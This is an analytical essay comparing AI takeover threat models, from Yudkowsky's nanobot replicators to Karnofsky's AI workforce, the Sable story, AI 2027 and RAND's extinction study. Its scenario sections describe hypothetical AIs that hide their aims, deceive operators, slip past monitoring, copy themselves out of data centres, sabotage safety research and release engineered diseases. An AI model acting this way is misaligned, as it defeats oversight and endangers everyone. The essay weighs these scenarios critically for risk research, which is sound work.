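Selection is also poor at producing changes that are useful only in combination. A nerve to the giraffe's throat runs down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. In fish the same route was direct. Rerouting the nerve would take a handful of simultaneous mutations, each useless without the others. If five helpful genes were each present in a tenth of a population, only one animal in 100,000 would have all five. The authors think this explains why evolution produced freely rotating wheels only three times, all of them molecular, although any human engineer can see their uses. A molecular arm for placing atoms would be hard to evolve for the same reason, since it would do nothing for a cell until it was complete.

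Evolution's difficulty in making several changes at once is the most persuasive part of this answer. Its slowness is a less convincing argument for microbes, the living things most like nanobots. By the answer's own formula, a trillion bacteria would need about 1,800 generations to spread the same mutation, which would take under three months if they divided every hour. Huge populations and short generations would help much less with a machine that is useless until it is complete. So it is reasonable to think that evolution has missed many good designs for small machines, but this does not establish that airborne diamond-like replicators are among them.

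### Weak folds and strong bonds

Yudkowsky and Soares's next argument concerns materials. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. The chain folds into a shape held together by much weaker attractions. They compare these attractions to static cling and cite van der Waals forces, the slight attractions between nearby molecules. Hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water matter at least as much, though they are weak too. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule, or half a billionth of a billionth of a joule. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

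They think evolution uses such weak folds because weak folds are easy to modify. A random mutation can slightly alter a loosely held protein and leave it doing nearly the same job, occasionally a little better. A molecule with tight bonds throughout would be less likely to change in useful ways. Cells add strong bonds in special cases, such as the lignin in wood and the keratin in fingernails, but even there the bonds are sparse. Diamond is far stronger than wood mainly because its bonds are denser and more regular. They acknowledge that this regularity also makes diamond brittle.

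An engineer does not have to wait for lucky mutations and could choose the stronger materials from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares expect replicators made of these materials to cut through living cells much as a lawnmower cuts grass. But strength is useful only once the machine is built. Weak attractions help during assembly because parts that assemble themselves in water, like those of the T4 virus, can separate and rejoin if they fit badly. Strongly bonded parts are much harder to separate, so something has to put them in the right place the first time.

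### An artificial red blood cell

Yudkowsky and Soares use a 1998 design by Robert Freitas to estimate how far biology falls short of physical limits. Red blood cells carry oxygen with haemoglobin, a protein animals have used for a very long time. A human red blood cell is about seven microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across and contains around 280 million haemoglobin molecules. Freitas asked how much more oxygen an engineer could pack into the same volume.

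His artificial cell is a hollow sphere one micron across, with a shell of diamond or corundum, the mineral in rubies and sapphires. He calculated that the shell should withstand at least 100,000 atmospheres, but his design uses only 1,000, which leaves a hundredfold margin of safety. At that pressure, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as the same volume of red blood cells, and it could store a similar amount of carbon dioxide. A person with enough of these cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

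Besides calculating the pressure, Freitas designed the cell to draw glucose from the blood for power and to use tiny sensors and a mechanical computer made of sliding rods. He also checked whether the cells would settle out of the blood faster than natural ones do. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that his exact design would fail, but they argue that engineering needs only one success. The many unworkable flying machines of the seventeenth century showed only that working designs were hard to find, not that flight was impossible.

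That reply is a fair defence of physical possibility, but it helps less with the takeover scenario, in which the AI has to find a working design quickly. The example also concerns a machine that does not copy itself. Biology may be hundreds of times worse at storing oxygen than it could be and still be close to the best achievable at reproducing in the wild, because organisms have been under constant pressure to reproduce well.

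### What *Nanosystems* claims

Freitas built on *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book in which Drexler tried to calculate what molecular machines could do. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the book's central idea with LEGO. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks until some join. Ribosomes can join pieces in a specified order, but each piece is an amino acid of ten to twenty-five atoms, like a small group of bricks already stuck together. Mechanosynthesis would let a builder place the bricks one at a time.

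Much of *Nanosystems* consists of designs small enough to analyse. One planetary gear has about 3,500 atoms, compared with about 10,000 in a haemoglobin molecule and more than 100,000 in a ribosome. Drexler generally chose designs that were easy to analyse over those that would perform best. For example, he analysed computers made of moving diamond rods because in 1992 it was harder to predict how electronic ones would behave at that scale. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated that a more ambitious design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although their assumptions were less cautious.

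This caution is why Yudkowsky treats the book as a minimum estimate of AI power. If a deliberately unambitious design would work, better ones probably would too. This inference holds as long as the designer was cautious about the parts most likely to fail. Pessimistic figures for heat or strength don't account for an obstacle the designer left out, such as an unwanted chemical reaction at the tip of a molecular arm.

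Yudkowsky and Soares would make the first arm by starting with proteins and working up to tougher tools, much as Drexler proposed in 1986. They consider it "almost certainly possible" for DNA to encode tiny devices that manipulate single atoms. They don't demonstrate this step, though the whole scenario depends on it.

By their account, machines of the kind Drexler describes would double every hour, using sunlight for power and air for raw material. (The kilogram-scale factory in the same book would take longer.) The authors acknowledge that some organisms already reproduce faster, so on this estimate nanobots would not breed faster than bacteria. Their advantages would be that they are tougher, can follow new instructions, and can build things that bacteria cannot.

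Drexler told GiveWell that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. A takeover would not require one, but its requirements would still be demanding, since the machines would have to survive and copy themselves outdoors and make the AI's computers and power supplies.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways in which such machines could end humanity. The AI could spread them through the air until nearly everyone had inhaled one, then have them all release a toxin at once. Or people could die as a side effect of the machines turning the Earth's surface into something else. For the second case, they cite Freitas's calculation that replicators about a micron across could black out the sky and consume the biosphere in less than three days. They treat this as a middling estimate because some of its assumptions were too cautious and others were not, and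 they suggest that the fastest physically possible time might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Even at thirty days, an AI with a few months' lead would have enough time to destroy its competitors.

In the paper, which is on the Foresight Institute's website, Freitas also wrote that machines capable of this "will not be easy to build". His estimate of how fast they could spread assumes a working replicator already exists, so it does not account for the difficulty of building one.

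### How much the authors rest on the example

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology to indicate how powerful a safe AI would have to be. He argues that whoever first builds a safe and very capable AI will have to use it to stop others from building unsafe ones. His example is nanomachines that hunt down and burn every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He says he does not advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He also argues that developers could not train an AI for such work by trial and error in a safe setting, because a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too dangerous. They would have to hope that good behaviour learned on easier tasks carried over. Without nanobots, the argument would need another example of a task that was both powerful enough to protect the world and too dangerous to practise.

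The 2025 book depends much less on nanotechnology. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world with no such technology. They also say that an AI able to build nanotechnology might start with something faster or more efficient. They still expect a superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, and say it would most likely develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

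*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves the method open because, as Adler explains in a review, it separates "hard calls" about the path events will take from "easy calls" about where they will end. Nobody can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt in a cup of water. The distinction is sound, so an objection to one detail of a scenario need not count against the forecast. But people are confident about ice because they have often watched it melt and understand why it does. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so confidence in the forecast has to come from argument. The nanotechnology essay is one of the few attempts in that argument to estimate numerically what a superintelligence could do.

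For the takeover story in the printed book, they deliberately chose an AI with no general ability to build things atom by atom.

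## The case that networked computers and existing technology are enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could win without nanotechnology. Other writers argue that even AIs about as capable as people could take over by means that already exist or nearly do. If they are right, proving that nanobots cannot work would not make people much safer.

Karnofsky made this argument in his 2022 Cold Takes essay. He expects many readers to find Bostrom's case about superpowers convincing, but he thinks the danger does not depend on it. His own case rests on the size of the AI population. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large population of AIs.

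### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a customer very little to run. So a developer that has just trained an AI to do the work of a skilled remote employee already has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from the "biological anchors" report, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would be able to transform the world. He assumed that this would happen fairly soon, in about 2036. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic:

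- Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

That comes to roughly 300 million copies working for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, this is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader.

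Both inputs are guesses. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy is about ten times higher than Karnofsky's, which by itself would reduce the population to about 30 million. His training figure is about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, and is at about the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of how much an AI would need. He chose inputs that let AI arrive early, and says her central estimates would give an even larger population, but later.

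The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were thirty times too high, because the developer could still run about ten million full-time workers, several times the number of people in the US armed forces. A more practical difficulty is that a company might have spent nearly all its money on training and be unable to pay for as much computing again. Karnofsky expects that investors who funded the project when it was speculative would readily fund it again once it had worked.

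He treats 300 million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

But the estimate measures labour, which is only part of power. Three hundred million workers limited to computers could write software and trade shares, but they could not mine copper or guard a building. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how the AIs turn paid work into control of physical things.

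### From workers to a defended base

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. In his scenario, the first developer uses copies of its AI to earn money and improve the technology. Other organisations then adopt AIs to make business decisions, drive cars, operate robots and perhaps fly military drones. He assumes these AIs want to overthrow humanity, but they mostly do their jobs, since an early attack would fail and good behaviour brings them more responsibility. A few get caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI.

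The AIs' weakness is that most of them run in a few places that people could bomb or switch off. They need a headquarters of their own, and Cold Takes describes several ways to get one:

- The AIs recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and these people rent servers and buy land. On paper the property belongs to humans, so the authorities would find it hard to spot.
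- They threaten someone important, such as a political leader or the head of a company that runs many AIs.
- They deceive the company that owns their servers, so that managers see profitable work while the machines do something else.
- They defend a piece of territory with military equipment that they already operate, or make a deal with a government that will protect them.

The AIs could combine these, for example by deceiving a company long enough to recruit allies elsewhere. Once they had a base, they would use it to make money, buy more property and build robots and weapons. Outsiders might know that the AIs wanted independence and were doing some unethical things, but not how dangerous they were. By the time the danger was obvious, the base might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate. The AIs might also have moved underground or spread across several sites.

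When the attack came, AIs all over the world would join in. People could shut down the ones they noticed, but they would then lose the servers and robots they had come to depend on, while the base kept its own. In a heavily automated economy, switching off every computer that might be hostile would cause much of the damage the attackers intended.

Karnofsky also suggests that a more cautious world, in which people run very few human-level AIs, may be no safer. Such a world would be full of computers that could run AIs but don't, which he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit helpers, earn money and rent more machines. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people running an investment business. The AI would also have few rivals for the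 available hardware.

The argument is hard to refute by objecting to one method at a time, because an AI that failed to get a base one way could try another. But all the methods require large numbers of AIs to plan together without anyone finding out, so a reliable way to detect such planning would block most of them.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs cooperated against them. He is answering the common objection that many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, so no single one could win. If the AIs cooperated, the outcome would depend on their numbers and resources compared with those of humans. That is correct, but he assumes the cooperation and leaves the reasons for another time. Copies of one system might well share a goal, but AIs from rival companies might not, and conflict between them could give people time to react.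 Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that AIs developed by similar methods would have more in common with each other than with humans, though he grants that there is no clear answer.

### Which ability would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a different reason to look beyond nanobots. His reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that by the time an AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people by more boring means or have radically advanced human research.

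An AI that could invent nanotechnology and use it to take over would be extraordinarily capable. Weaker AIs would probably come first, since developers improve their systems over many versions. Those weaker AIs could already do easier things, such as breaking into computers on a large scale, running companies or designing better conventional weapons. If those abilities were enough for a takeover, a hostile AI would not need to wait for nanotechnology. If not, people would have been using the weaker AIs for research, so the first AI able to build nanobots would appear in a world with much better technology than today's.

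The second possibility would change the nanobot scenario a great deal. In *AGI Ruin*, a single AI uses a laboratory order and an unwitting helper to surprise a world that has nothing comparable. On Christiano's account, people would have other AIs that were almost as good, and perhaps better sensors and medicines, or even some molecular technology. This would not guarantee safety, because the other AIs might be hostile too.

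Christiano's argument depends on nanobots being harder to develop than some other means of taking over or speeding up research, and on AI progress being gradual enough for the difference to matter. It can hold even if nanobots are possible and not especially difficult. But if an AI went from harmless to superintelligent in a week, it would gain the ability to build nanobots at almost the same time as more ordinary abilities.

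Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is plausible. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Sable, the AI in their book, could have gone straight to superintelligence if its developer had simply told it to improve itself. They compare this to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb, and to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, a year after experts had said that AI would not soon master language.

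These examples are better evidence of public surprise than of sudden technical progress. The bomb astonished the public, but thousands of people had spent years building the factories that made its fuel. ChatGPT came after several earlier versions of the same kind of model, which had been publicly described. A hidden project might still leave the public unprepared for a capable AI, even if progress inside the laboratory were gradual. Christiano's point about order would hold, but fewer people would benefit from the weaker versions.

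### Losing control without an attack

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had already told a two-part story of how people might lose control without nanobots or a secret headquarters. He rejected the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The first part involves no malicious actor. Machine learning is good at achieving measurable goals, but many things people care about are hard to measure. A police force might, for example, ask an AI to reduce crime and judge it by the number of reported crimes. The AI could succeed by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. As AIs take over more of the economy and government, Christiano expects society to get better at improving its measured results and worse at noticing what they don't capture. He calls this going out "with a whimper".

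The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well while people are watching. Christiano thinks such systems could spread through important institutions and later cause a sudden breakdown (going out "with a bang"), perhaps when a war or another crisis makes it harder for people to respond. By then, people would have spent years handing over responsibility. Robots they had paid for would probably do most of the fighting, and people who tried to take back control might have to fight those robots.

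In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. He imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees", more than ten for every living person. Nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI that did not want the change undone. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

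*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea to whole societies, arguing that small improvements in AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no single advance transformed the world and no AI was openly hostile. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs could fill these roles more cheaply, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Competition would push each organisation to automate even if its leaders disliked the overall result.

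*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path. Capable AI spreads widely and displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to live. Nobody intends this outcome, and many AIs and organisations contribute to it, so there is no single system to switch off. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people without jobs still have an income.

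Whether this counts as a takeover is debatable. People would have approved most of the individual steps, though few would have chosen the result. It would meet the definition if AIs ended up with lasting control that people wanted back and could not recover. None of the three tasks would be much of an obstacle, because people would supply the resources, see no attack to resist, and automate the upkeep themselves.

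Karnofsky is less worried than Kulveit and colleagues about social disruption that falls short of an attack. In Cold Takes he lists mass unemployment and misinformation as real concerns, but says that if they were the worst AI could do, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. Civilisation came through two world wars and vast changes in daily life without seeming close to collapse. Gradualists could reply that people remained necessary throughout those upheavals, and that AI might change this.

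*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a substantial assumption, because people who were losing their jobs and influence would still have votes for some time, and a slump in consumer spending could cut the money available for new chips. A gradual scenario needs a reason why neither would halt the process. Competition between countries is one plausible reason, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit technologies they all feared.

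### "Stuxnet, not Skynet"

The slogan "Stuxnet, not Skynet" expresses the view that an AI would be more likely to win by quietly corrupting the systems people rely on than by fighting a robot war. Skynet is the military AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It interfered with the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

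Power stations, waterworks and factories use computerized controllers, so software can damage physical things without a robot or a nanobot. Stuxnet did this while showing false readings to the people supervising the machines. In a more ambitious scenario, an AI becomes the trusted adviser of the company that runs it and secretly replaces rival companies' systems with copies of itself. Competing governments then automate their factories and armies for fear of falling behind, and human experts monitor everything through software that the AI controls. This could take months or twenty years. Killing people would be comparatively easy, and the AI would wait to do it until the economy could run without them.

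Supporters of this view argue that the stronger side can win without a secret weapon, as it has in the past. The Spaniards who defeated the Aztecs had steel, gunpowder and greater resistance to disease, but otherwise relied on ordinary attacks and sieges. They also had many thousands of local allies, and the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would hope to have allies too. Humans have killed most of the world's chimpanzees through hunting, disease and the destruction of forests, even though killing them is illegal.

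Stuxnet is modest evidence that an AI could take over using networked computers and existing technology. It required detailed knowledge of one plant, and Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards. It also broke machines, whereas an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep most machines running. An attack that blacked out a continent might kill many people but also shut down the AI's own data centres. The most useful lesson from Natanz is that malware can falsify what operators see on their screens, since most proposals for supervising AI assume that people can trust their instruments.

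### The Sable story

The takeover story in the printed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on several of these ideas. In it, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable in the near future. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines, and reasons in numbers that people cannot read as words. One night Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs to work on difficult mathematics problems. Its thinking changes until the company's monitoring no longer detects dangerous ideas, and it forms a plan to gain more freedom. It avoids solving the most famous problem so that it doesn't attract attention.

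Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to business customers. The AI steals a copy of itself and runs it elsewhere on 2,000 GPUs, one hundredth of the number it had that night. Over the next two months, its copies take remote jobs, run scams, befriend lonely people and seek access to robots and biology laboratories. After another three months, rival AI projects become its main concern. It sabotages several, but cannot reach some military laboratories, which might build a competitor.

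Sable needs to weaken humanity without losing the people who keep its computers running. It arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes cancer. Each patient needs an individual treatment that can't be worked out without Sable's help, so people devote every GPU in the world to running Sable, which can now choose whom to save. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers ends all opposition to automation. The cancers return a year later, and factories make humanoid robots to replace the people who die.

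The disease brings Sable closer to all three goals of a takeover. Sable gains computing power, loses its most likely opponents (many AI researchers die early) and gets robots for upkeep. A weapon that killed everyone at once, as in *AGI Ruin*, would have left Sable with nobody to repair its servers.

The Argument's summary calls Sable superintelligent when it releases the virus, but in the study guide's fuller account it becomes superintelligent only at the end. Until then it is afraid to redesign itself because the changes might alter its goals. It solves this problem three years after leaving Galvanic and then improves very quickly. In about a week of experiments, it develops improved versions of the ribosome, which it uses to build self-copying molecular machines. By the time this nanotechnology appears in the book, robots and copies of Sable already run most of what remains of civilisation.

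Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they tried to tell an "especially slow and comprehensible" story from among the plausible ones. They do not predict its details, but in the supplement's list of questions about the story, they call the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible.

Some of Sable's advantages may also be unnecessary. A video version of the story leaves out Sable's long-term memory and its special ability to use more machines. AI in Context's notes for the video, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain that the makers wanted viewers to see that better versions of existing AI might be dangerous enough.

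The story nevertheless goes somewhat beyond existing technology. Nobody has made a disease like Sable's, and the story needs factories that can produce humanoid robots in huge numbers. The outbreak also depends on some luck, including a distracted security monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI with millions of copies would get many chances to be lucky. That is reasonable, but people could also discover the AI through its failed attempts, and the story contains few of them.

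### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain keeps going after it finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, or 15 million researchers by simple multiplication. This is about a twentieth of Karnofsky's estimate, but the workers are more capable. They speed up research only about 50 times, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

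OpenBrain's safety team catches Agent-4 sabotaging research meant to keep its successor under control, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, since a Chinese project is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Within months, most senior American officials rely on Agent-5 for advice.

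In *AI 2027*, the AI never escapes from its data centre. *AI 2027* says in its notes that an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because someone would probably notice and the AI gains more by seeming trustworthy. It also avoids giving the AI magical powers of persuasion, and suggests that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a similar scenario to examine how well the US government would respond to an AI emergency. In that scenario, an AI wins the trust of a company's staff with useful discoveries, then helps its supporters argue that they, rather than the advocates of caution, should have power.

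Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027. It waits because people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, so they could probably shut it down. Instead it persuades the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, and Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries create special zones where AIs direct factory construction. By the end of 2028 these factories are making a million robots a month.

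In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually carries out a bargain between the two AIs. Karnofsky left open how AIs with different goals might cooperate, and this is one possible answer. They could build a new AI that carries out their agreement, and monitor each other while it replaces them.

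In the AI 2027 scenario, the robot economy has grown by 2030 to need the land where people live, so the AI Consensus-1 spreads engineered diseases through major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The AIs are already in control before the attack, and everyone knows that they could overpower humans. AI 2027 dates the last plausible chance of human control to December 2027, more than two years earlier.

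Much of this case depends on rapid industrial growth. The paper estimates that a robot economy working alone would double in about a year, and supports this with a calculation that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But building another factory is different from making cars, and a car factory buys steel, chips and electricity from thousands of suppliers. The paper responds that AIs would start by converting existing factories and trading with the human economy, and it describes its figures as very uncertain. If doubling took five years, the AI would need people for much longer, and people would have more time to change their minds.

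The scenario also gives OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies, which made more sense in 2025 than a year later. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from the state of the industry in early 2026 and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. More companies would mean more AIs to bargain with and more chances that one of them would expose the others.

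### Six scenarios compared

Of the six scenarios, only Karnofsky's doesn't require AIs smarter than people. *AI 2027* needs no molecular machines, but it assumes superintelligence from the end of 2027, so someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has reason to reject it along with the nanobot scenarios. The Sable story falls between Karnofsky's scenario and *AI 2027* because its AI becomes superintelligent only after it has nearly won.

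The scenarios also differ in what people contribute. In the nanobot scenarios, the AI needs a laboratory to fill an order and perhaps one person to help. In the other three, people provide most of the hardware, money and authority, and the AI spends much of the time waiting for them.

| Scenario | Capability assumed | Gaining resources | Overcoming resistance | Keeping hardware running | Time taken | New technology needed |
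|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Superintelligence, possibly thinking a million times faster than people | Mail-order proteins and one paid or deceived helper | Acts too fast for people to respond | Molecular machines build what it needs | About a week after it solves protein folding | Self-copying molecular machines |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence far better than civilisation at key skills | Secret preparation, with an escape if necessary | Hides its aims, then strikes | Not specified | Not specified | Nanotechnology in his example, though other means might do |
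| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Very capable AI with internet access | Emailed DNA sequences and one helper | Kills everyone within the same second | Works only if the machines can also maintain computers | Not specified | Airborne, diamond-like replicators |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Hundreds of millions of AIs with roughly human ability | Paid work, trading, hacking and human allies | Hides, deters attack, then builds a larger force | Its own factories and robots | Not specified | Human-level AI and capable robots, perhaps new weapons |
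| Sable story, 2025 | Advanced AI that becomes superintelligent at the end | Theft, remote jobs, then every GPU in the world | Sabotages rivals and spreads a disease that only it can treat | Spares useful workers until robots replace them | About three years | An engineered disease and mass-produced humanoid robots |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence | Company and government hand them over | Wins officials' trust, bargains with the rival AI, then uses disease and drones | Robot economy | Just under three years, from September 2027 to mid-2030 | Advanced robots, factories and biological weapons |

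## The case that neither kind of scenario shows a route to takeover

Every scenario compared above depends on at least one step that nobody has carried out, such as building an airborne replicator or a million robots a month. Some sceptics think nobody has described a believable route from AI to human extinction. Others expect AI to become very capable but doubt that this would give it control of anything important. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, tried to settle part of the dispute by working out whether an AI could kill everyone.

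### "No plausible mechanism"

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) argued in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that chatbots had "no plausible mechanism" for ending humanity. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) He listed ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked how a program that produces text could cause each one.

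Smith thought it would be absurd to let a chatbot's text output fire nuclear weapons, and that robots do not act by reading text. He argued that a chatbot might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by repeating what a determined search of the literature would turn up anyway. He admitted that a chatbot could technically talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already try this, so he thought weapons that persuasion alone could unlock would be unsafe with or without AI. He wanted governments to protect those weapons against human folly instead of slowing AI down.

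Smith also discussed a version of the mail-order scenario, in which AIs steal money, trick a laboratory into building a bacterium and pay someone to release it. He objected that LLMs could not use a banking system unless engineers built them to, and that they ran only when a person prompted them. This fairly described the chatbots of early 2023, but it is now out of date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

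His comparison with a search engine has also weakened. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) calls it a reasonable response to early systems, but points out that newer models are increasingly good at combining scattered findings into something a person can act on, which is much of what an outstanding scientist does. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) challenges the idea that the need for hands-on laboratory know-how protects people from bioweapons. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. But these arguments concern what people could do with AI's help, and an AI acting for itself would still need someone or something to do the laboratory work.

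Smith limited his claim to LLMs and allowed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, "might indeed kill us all". Commenters complained that few people who worried about AI safety thought existing chatbots would destroy the world. His essay is therefore a weak objection to Yudkowsky or Karnofsky, who both describe far more capable systems. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, went further the same year, saying he had read the literature of the "doomsayers" and could see no pathway from AI to extinction or the end of civilisation.

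Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, was more tentative. He wrote in 2023 that the causal story from training GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the sudden death of his children and all other carbon-based life had too many gaps for him to fill in. But he mainly doubted that an AI would have the motive. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he said he did not believe that intelligence and goals were as independent in practice as Yudkowsky's argument requires. He thought an AI that had mastered human moral philosophy might well question an instruction to turn people into paperclips.

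Aaronson gave a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity. He joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had taken the geometric mean of what his friends in the rationalist community might consider sane (about 50 percent) and what his other friends might (about 0.1 percent). That comes to roughly 2 percent, but the calculation doesn't show whether any particular mechanism would work.

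Aaronson has since moved closer to the people he was criticising. After reading a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he wrote that governments needed to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should press them to be. He still doubted that an AI could release nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface in hours or days, because "there must be practical bottlenecks" that the book had not fully accounted for. He was less sceptical about hacking. When a reader asked about *AI 2027*, he replied that he could not rule out self-replicating AI agents taking charge of critical infrastructure and weapons systems within two years.

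Smith's later remarks are less clearly a change of mind, because he had already called the risk from AGI unknowable in his 2023 essay. In December 2025, he wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that the consequences of inventing a superintelligence seemed, at first blush, "utterly unknowable". He compared the question to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills.

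Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument is the natural reply to a demand for a mechanism, since a superintelligence should find a plan at least as good as the best one people can describe. In Smith's analogy, being unable to describe a bulldozer would not have saved the ants' anthill from one. This is a good reason not to treat a failure to imagine a route to takeover as evidence of safety. But that failure isn't evidence of danger either, because the ants would have been just as ignorant if humans had never invented bulldozers.

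People who worry about extinction from AI have tried to describe how it could happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. A sceptic can still ask how hard each scenario would be to carry out.

### RAND's attempt to find an extinction threat

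RAND researchers took up that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation would not qualify. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction, but not whether it would try.

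They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate):

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world, the team expected some people to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. They considered an AI that governments put into the chain of command, one that deceives leaders into firing, and one that breaks into the control systems. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.
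- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought an AI could probably deploy a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, but it would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could neither call this a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.
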